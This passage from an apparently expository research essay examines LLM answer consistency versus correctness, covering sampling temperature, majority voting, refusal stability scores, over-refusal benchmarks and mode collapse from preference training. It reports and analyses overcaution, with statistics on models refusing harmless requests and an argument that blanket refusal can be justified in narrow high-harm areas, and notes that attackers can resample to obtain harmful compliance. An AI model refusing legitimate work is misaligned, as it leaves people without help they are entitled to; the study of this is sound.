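| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% | 0.45 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The two models have the same entropy at every temperature. Lowering the temperature to zero makes both perfectly consistent, but one is always right and the other always wrong. This doesn't change either model's weights, the numbers set during training.

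Longer answers can behave more strangely, because the decoder applies the temperature to each token and not to the answer's overall position. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes", which is wrong, 40% of the time, and with "No", "Please" or "Don't", which all begin right answers, 20% of the time each. At temperature 1 it is wrong 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the error rate rises to 57%, and near 0 the model is always wrong, because "Yes" is the most likely single token.

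Developers can also reduce dispersion by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. If each sample is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent samples is wrong 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, under which adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the theorem to repeated samples and shows that when each sample is right less than half the time, the chance of a correct majority shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows.

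Voting on positions would give the right answer for the model with three ways to begin a right answer, since 60% of its samples are right at temperature 1. Two methods that both reduce dispersion can therefore have opposite effects on the same model's answers.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) shows the voting effect in practice. The researchers asked language models to judge whether research reports and coding work met specific requirements, then compared the verdicts with human labels. Majority voting improved accuracy overall. But on requirements where a single verdict was usually wrong, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5%, 4.4% and 2.4% as the researchers added votes. It necessarily reached zero at nine votes, because they had used the same nine verdicts to select these requirements.

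Averaging probabilities preserves more information than voting, but neither method corrects bias. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a difficult science test, and averaged the model's stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. An average of 60% for the wrong answer still shows that the model was divided, whereas a majority vote hides this.

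### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. They call a test reliable if repeating it gives similar scores, and valid if the scores reflect what the test is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. This matches the distinction between variance and bias.

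In classical test theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a "true score" $T$ and an error $E$. The name is misleading. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) explains that the true score is only the average a person would get over endless repeats of the test. So the true score of the faulty scale includes the extra two kilograms.

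Reliability does limit validity. Let $\rho_{XY}$ be the correlation between a test and an outside criterion, such as a doctor's diagnosis, and let $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ be their reliabilities. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's formula for the effect of random error:

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{T(X)T(Y)}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\rho_{XY}| \le \sqrt{\rho_X}$$

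The term $\rho_{T(X)T(Y)}$ is the correlation between the two true scores. Neither it nor $\rho_Y$ can exceed 1, which gives the limit on the right. A test with a reliability of 0.64 can therefore have a validity of at most 0.8. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the popular form of this principle to language models, which is that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. The exact limit is a little looser, because it is the square root of the reliability. A perfectly reliable test can have a validity as high as 1, but it may also have no validity at all.

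Selecting for consistency can even make a test less useful. Smits and colleagues had diagnoses for 242 patients and their answers to ten questions about depression, and they chose five of the questions in two ways. The five that agreed best with one another scored 0.80 on Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, and correlated 0.33 with the diagnosis. The five that best predicted the diagnosis scored 0.63 on alpha and correlated 0.40 with it. Questions that agree tend to repeat the same information, while more varied questions can pick up different aspects of the illness. Alpha also underestimates the reliability of varied questions, so the result does not violate the square-root limit.

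*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same gap in 17 language models. The researchers gave the models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with behavior in realistic tasks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as 150 human participants did, though many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. They judged the reliability moderate overall.

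Models that scored as less sexist on questionnaires tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in reference letters, and models that scored as less racist tended to differ more in the neighborhoods they recommended to Black and white users. One possible reason is that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training and a request for a reference letter doesn't. The study used only one task for each trait, so other tasks might give different results. But it shows how a model could repeatedly give an acceptable opinion on a questionnaire and act against it when given a task.

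The comparison with psychological testing is limited because reliability describes a test given to a population, and a single model has no population. In test theory, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. If every model gave the same answer every time, consistency would be perfect, but both variances would be zero and reliability would be undefined. Similarly, Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of language models.

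Variation between answers also means something different in psychology than in language model testing. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that psychologists assume a person has fairly stable traits and use reliability mainly to judge the test, whereas a language model's own answers are partly random. A psychologist can reasonably average away a stray answer as noise, but a stray answer from a model in public use is part of the model's behavior. If the model complies with a request for bomb-making instructions in one sample out of 20, about one in 20 people who send that request will get them.

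## Does a model that always refuses count as safe?

Many safety tests send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. A model that helps in one sample out of 20 will usually pass. Larsen measured how often a single answer misleads in this way, and used the Safety Stability Index (SSI) to score how consistently each model either refused or complied across samples. The index exposes a real problem with single-sample testing, but it gives its top score both to a model that refuses every request and to one that never refuses.

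### How steady are refusals?

Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt's SSI is the fraction of its 20 labels that match the most common one, so it is 1 when all the labels are the same and about a third when the three labels are nearly equally common. The table gives each model's average SSI over the 876 prompts.

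| Model | Mean SSI | Prompts with a changed decision | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Decisions changed on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. When Larsen calculated the SSI separately at each temperature, the average fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, as expected, since a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least steady, with a mean SSI of 0.568 and full compliance 46% of the time. Requests about self-harm, where the rule is clearer, averaged 0.990, though there were only 15 of them.

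Some of the changed decisions came from the judge's labeling. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labeled the answers of two of the models, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Keeping only the answers with matching labels cut the share of prompts with a changed decision from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may also have removed answers that were borderline, so the difference is not a clean estimate of the judges' error.

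Larsen then asked how many samples an evaluator needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one randomly chosen answer matched the majority label of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts. The majority label of three answers matched it on 95.1%, and that of ten on 97.8%. He also compared single answers with the majority of five at the same temperature. Their labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at high temperatures.

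One sample can mislead, and these figures probably understate how much. If a model refuses a request 12 times and complies 8 times, the majority label is "refusal", so an evaluator who saw a single refusal would count as having judged the model correctly. But an attacker could ask again. For the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one full compliance, Larsen calculated that the median number of tries an attacker should expect to need was two.

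### Steadiness is not refusal

Anyone choosing among the four models by stability would have picked Gemma 3 12B, which also refused least often. It fully complied in about 7% of its answers, compared with 1% for Qwen 3 8B, which tied for the lowest stability score (SSI). Four models are too few to establish a trend.

The models fully complied least often at temperature 1 (3.0% of answers), even though their decisions were least stable at that setting. Larsen suspects that they were writing less coherent text rather than behaving more safely.

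Within each model, prompts that drew more compliance also had lower stability, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This seems to favor the index, but much of the correlation follows from how the SSI is calculated. Each additional compliance lowers the SSI for a prompt the model usually refuses and raises it for one the model usually complies with. The correlations are negative largely because these models refused most of the prompts, and a model that usually complied would tend to show the opposite pattern.

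The test set also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't detect over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A model that refused every request, even one asking how to boil an egg, would get a perfect SSI and a perfect refusal rate.

### Four models and twenty requests

Suppose an evaluator sends four models 10 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, many times each. The right behavior is to refuse the harmful requests and help with the others. The first model always refuses, the second always complies, the third is always right, and the fourth is right 90% of the time on every request.

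| Model | Wrong on harmful requests | Wrong on harmless requests | Wrong overall | Mean SSI | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always complies | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.325 |

The last model has an entropy of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats on each request. It has the worst consistency scores of the four models but the second-best behavior. The other three have identical consistency scores, although one makes no mistakes and two are wrong half the time.

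Pooling all the answers before calculating the entropy would make the measure more misleading. The perfect model refuses half the requests and helps with the other half, so its pooled entropy would be 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two labels. The two models that ignore what the user is asking for would still score zero.

A better summary is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0 for the models that always refuse or always comply, 1 for the perfect model and 0.8 for the one that is right 90% of the time. Unlike the SSI, it requires someone to decide beforehand which requests are harmful.

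### Should training penalize inconsistent refusal?

Larsen suggests in passing that safety training could benefit from "explicitly penalizing inconsistent refusal behavior". He does not test the idea, and its effect would depend on how a model behaves before the penalty is applied.

Let $q$ be the probability that a model complies with a harmful request. A simple penalty on inconsistency is $\lambda q(1-q)$, the variance times a weight $\lambda$. Its slope, $\lambda(1-2q)$, is positive when $q$ is below one half and negative when it is above. Training that reduces the penalty would therefore push a compliance rate of 30% toward zero and one of 70% toward 100%.

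In practice a developer would probably combine this with a penalty on compliance itself:

$$L(q) = q + \lambda q(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = 1 + \lambda(1-2q)$$

The extra term helps with requests that the model already refuses most of the time, because it pushes harder against occasional lapses. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, the combined penalty never pushes toward compliance. But if $\lambda$ is 2, the penalty's slope turns negative when the compliance rate $q$ is above 0.75, so a model that complies 80% of the time would learn to comply always.

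If a model refuses a harmless request 70% of the time, a penalty on inconsistency alone would push it to refuse every time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse harmful prompts more strongly can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A developer who tried the penalty and evaluated it on Larsen's test set would see stability improve but would have no way to notice new refusals of harmless requests.

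### How researchers measure over-refusal

The Python question resembles those in *XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing a few words, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The test includes unsafe prompts because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts.

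Scoring refusals also takes some judgment, since a model can avoid a request without openly declining it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal when the prompt is harmless.

Current models rarely fail the older tests. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten benchmarks to six commercial models for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of persuasion. The table shows how often the models refused prompts from three harmless sets and one harmful set, StrongREJECT.

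| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

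Haiku 4.5 refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but it also refused almost half of the harmless prompts in FalseReject. Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many harmful prompts but only a third as many harmless ones, so a high refusal rate on harmful requests does not require a high rate of over-refusal.

These figures cover only refusals the model wrote itself. Companies also run classifiers, separate programs that can block a request before or while the model answers. Opus 5's classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, for a total of 23.6%. Including these blocks moves Opus 5 from the lowest refusal rate of the six models on that benchmark to the third highest. The classifier also blocked 16.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, so Opus 5's protection against harmful requests was better than the table suggests.

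Jordan also tested whether mistaken refusals are consistent. He gave each model the harmless or controversial prompts it had refused, four more times each. The new answers mixed refusal with compliance on only 2–15% of these prompts, depending on the model. The most permissive way of handling disagreements between the judges raised the range to 22–34.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain. But most first refusals were stable, so a test that looks for changed answers would miss most of this over-refusal.

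Developers' own reports, known as system cards, often give much lower over-refusal rates because they use different prompts. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and responded safely to 99.78% of harmful ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

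Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for a general link between the two kinds of mistake in 21 open models. They ran every model at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, so all 21 would have looked fairly consistent. Yet on OR-Bench the models ranged from nearly harmless to unhelpful and unsafe at once:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
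|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. With 21 models, this does not rule out a moderate link. The harmful-answer rates also depended substantially on which judge model labeled the answers. Airavata is still a clear case of a model that refused often without being safe.

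### A test with matched requests

The harmful and harmless prompts in most of these tests are about different things, so a model might separate them by topic or by alarming words. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by using 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. The requests in each set describe nearly the same task, with only the target protein changed. In one set, the user wants to design a molecule that binds to a common human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The paper calls these tiers benign, borderline and dual-use (able to serve either research or harm). The researchers sent each request to 19 models five times.

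| Model | Refused benign | Refused dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 comes close to the model in the worked example that always refuses, and Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the one that always complies. Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models and Llama the lowest, but neither distinguished much between the tiers. Both must also have been very consistent. Kimi refused 91.5% of the time even on the benign requests, and the most common label on a prompt is at least as frequent as refusal, so its average modal share on those requests was at least 91.5%. Grok 4.20 separated the tiers best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

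Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled. Refusals of dual-use requests could not rise because they were already at 100%. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which on its own might look like progress. Weidener and colleagues caution that nearly all the Anthropic refusals gave the same kind of policy reason, so they may come from filters around the model as well as the model itself.

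The dual-use tier is also debatable as a harmful set, because its requests describe legitimate research and a helpful answer is not clearly wrong. The researchers wrote 15 further requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. With these as the harmful set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, moving it from mediocre to one of the best models. Kimi and Llama stayed close to zero, at 0.085 and 0.013, so they score poorly with either set.

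### When refusing every time is right

A model should refuse those 15 requests every time, so any variation between refusing and helping is a fault. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, and seven of those never complied in 75 attempts.

Refusing a whole category of requests can also make sense when a model can't reliably tell which ones are harmful and helping with even one of those would do great damage. Suppose helping with one harmful request does as much damage as wrongly refusing $w$ harmless ones. In the example with 20 requests, the model that always refuses makes 10 wrongful refusals. The model that is right 90% of the time makes, on average, one wrongful refusal and helps with one harmful request, which together do as much damage as $1 + w$ wrongful refusals. Always refusing is therefore better if $w$ is above 9.

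The threshold depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, always refusing has a loss of 9,990 and the imperfect model has a loss of $999 + w$, so $w$ would have to exceed 8,991 for always refusing to be better. It might be that high for help with a pandemic pathogen, but hardly for song lyrics. Blanket refusal is easiest to defend in narrow areas where the possible harm is extreme.

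Anthropic's recent decisions show how hard it is to set the boundaries of such an area. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and expects to keep blocking some harmless uses.

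A developer can make strict refusals less of an obstacle for legitimate users by giving them another way to get help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI instead adds restrictions for some users. It trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people flagged as potentially high risk. Under either policy, the right response to a biology question can be a refusal for one user and help for another, so the reference answer has to specify who is asking.

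## Does preference training make answers uniform without making them right?

Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, often makes the model's answers more uniform, but it does not guarantee that they become more accurate. Mathematically, the standard method can turn a modest majority among those people into near-certainty in the model, whether or not the majority is right. Researchers use the term mode collapse for a model's concentration on a few answers when many are acceptable. They disagree about how much of this collapse preference training causes and how harmful the collapse is.

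### How preference training works

The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide it into three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$.
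3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

We call the model at the start of step 3 the starting model. Its usual name in the literature is "reference model", but it has nothing to do with the reference that defines right behavior.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the two scores:

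$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y$, the scores $r(y) = \ln p$ and $r(y') = \ln(1-p)$ fit the data exactly. Step 3 then looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the penalty, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL is the divergence used earlier to compare distributions, and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. To find the best $\pi$, define

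$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Putting in $r(y) = \ln p$ gives the result of Slocum and his co-authors:

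$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

The same result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the starting model gives both equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, so the trained model's odds of giving the preferred answer are $(0.8/0.2)^{10} = 4^{10}$, or about a million to one. It gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the power between 10 and 100.

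| Raters who prefer the answer | Model gives it, β = 1 | Model gives it, β = 0.1 | Model gives it, β = 0.01 | Entropy at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% | 0.67 |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% | 0.00001 |

The low entropy in the bottom row reflects the size of the majority and the value of $\beta$. The raters, split 80 to 20, had an entropy of 0.50 nats. The exponent makes the model's entropy far lower without adding any evidence about the question. If the 80% had preferred a popular misconception, the model would repeat it just as consistently.

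Inconsistent answers from a model don't show that the raters disagreed, either. If the starting model gave the preferred answer once for every million times it gave the other, the same training would make the two almost equally common.

The formula describes training that reaches its optimum. Developers stop real training earlier, and a reward model learns from many prompts at once, so the figures in the table are better read as showing which way training pushes answers than as forecasts.

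### Which part of the training is to blame?

Slocum and his co-authors blame the KL penalty. It does two jobs, keeping the model close to its starting point and preserving variety, and a single weight controls both. They propose a separate weight $\alpha$ for variety, which changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, so if the starting model is neutral, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters.

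GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, because small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, a setting they describe as common, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than an alternative that was equally likely before training becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. When two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a math problem usually do, training keeps them in the same ratio as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so an unusual correct solution remains less probable than a common one.

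In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary training runs produced a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, so the formula alone doesn't fully explain this result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. An earlier analysis, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also found that maximizing reward without a penalty leads to collapse.

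These explanations conflict less than they seem to. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal model gives only its highest-scoring answer. At the usual settings, the penalty preserves only a little variety.

Collapse was also avoidable in the experiment with 1 and 2. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards to make all answers above a quality threshold equally likely, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

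### Raters' taste for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes one cause of uniform answers to typicality bias in the preference data, meaning that raters tend to favor familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes evidence that raters tend to choose answers that are already likely under an untuned model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

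The formula shows what such a bias would do. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a small bonus for familiarity, $\varepsilon \ln \pi_0(y)$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and a starting split of 60 to 40 becomes 92 to 8. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of one sixth. The model becomes much more consistent, although neither answer is better than the other. Training can amplify raters' other preferences in the same way, including their preference for answers that agree with them.

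### How alike are models' answers?

The most prominent evidence of uniformity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled more than 70 models 50 times each on 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations, at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

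Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each answer they studied. Reward model scores matched the ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. This fits the idea that a single score poorly summarizes preferences that differ between people.

It is hard to say how surprising the similarity figures are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score much higher. The researchers instead measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on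 how the ideas were identified. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The original paper had reported two main clusters, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors, $e^H$, was only 1.86.

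People might concentrate on the river too, since the image goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Telling the models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A model's uniformity under one plain prompt is therefore partly a default that a user can change.

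*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. It counted exact matches, so it did not need embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

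Word frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern. Parikh calculated that if models chose among their observed answers in proportion to each word's general frequency, the top answer would average 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%. The one-word limit didn't create most of the effect either, since oak was just as dominant when answers could be any length. For painters, though, the favorite changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the limit was removed.

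When a model is asked for a tree, "oak" and "willow" are both good answers. A model that always answers "oak" is right every time, but it would be equally right if it sometimes answered "willow", so its consistency on questions like this is not evidence of quality.

### Where does the variety go?

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers were at each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average cosine distance between answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the model before any of this training.

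| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both Think and Instruct lost more variety in supervised fine-tuning than in preference training, though the difference was much larger for Think. Think had learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and imitating a narrow set of examples makes a model's answers less varied. Instruct learned from a broader set and had more variety left for preference training to remove. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety.

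Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest step toward the common answers in three families of open models. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. The stage responsible probably depends on the examples and the measure, so the preference formula explains only part of the uniformity in today's models.

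### When uniform answers are an improvement

Many questions have one right answer, and training that makes a model give it every time has succeeded. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the original Olmo model was right in 56% of attempts and the finished Think model in 93%. Training mostly made the model more reliable, since the original model could already solve nearly all the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

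Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so nearly all of it came from mistakes disappearing. On math problems 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following formatting instructions 83% did, so training had also narrowed the range of correct answers on these tasks.

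Raters can also disagree because some of them are wrong. Suppose a question has one right answer, which 80% of raters recognize. A model that copied the raters' split would be wrong 20% of the time, but a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would be wrong about once in a million. Slocum and his co-authors acknowledge this benefit. In HH-RLHF, the preference data they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers think much of this was random noise. Slocum's own method worked best at an intermediate setting, which still gave the majority more than its proportional share.

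The benefit depends on the majority being right. If only 40% of raters recognize the right answer, the same training makes the model wrong 98.3% of the time. On TruthfulQA, every Olmo model was less accurate when taking the most common of 16 answers than when using its single best guess. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on the misconceptions the test targets.

The formula also gives the same scores for an 80–20 split whether the minority raters were careless or had different values. In either case, training pushes the model further toward the majority answer. This removes an error if the minority was careless, but it removes a legitimate view if their values differed.

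### When the right answer is a spread

For some requests the reference is a distribution, as with the coin toss that should be heads half the time. Models trained to follow instructions are often bad at matching it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when every option should have been equally likely, more than 94% of samples gave the same one. On some requests, the most likely option scored more than 14 points above the alternative. Even at temperature 2, that gap gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring option.

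Slocum and his co-authors give a political example. A survey asks for the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose the goal is for the model's answers to match this distribution, $t$. The divergence from model to target is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, t) = \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{t_k}$$

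A model that always answers "minimum wage" has an entropy of zero, but its divergence from the target is $\ln(1/0.55) = 0.60$ nats. The divergence from target to model would be infinite, because the model never gives three of the answers that people chose. Preference training would come close to this extreme. If the reward for each policy is the logarithm of its share and the starting model is neutral, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model gives that answer 99.996% of the time.

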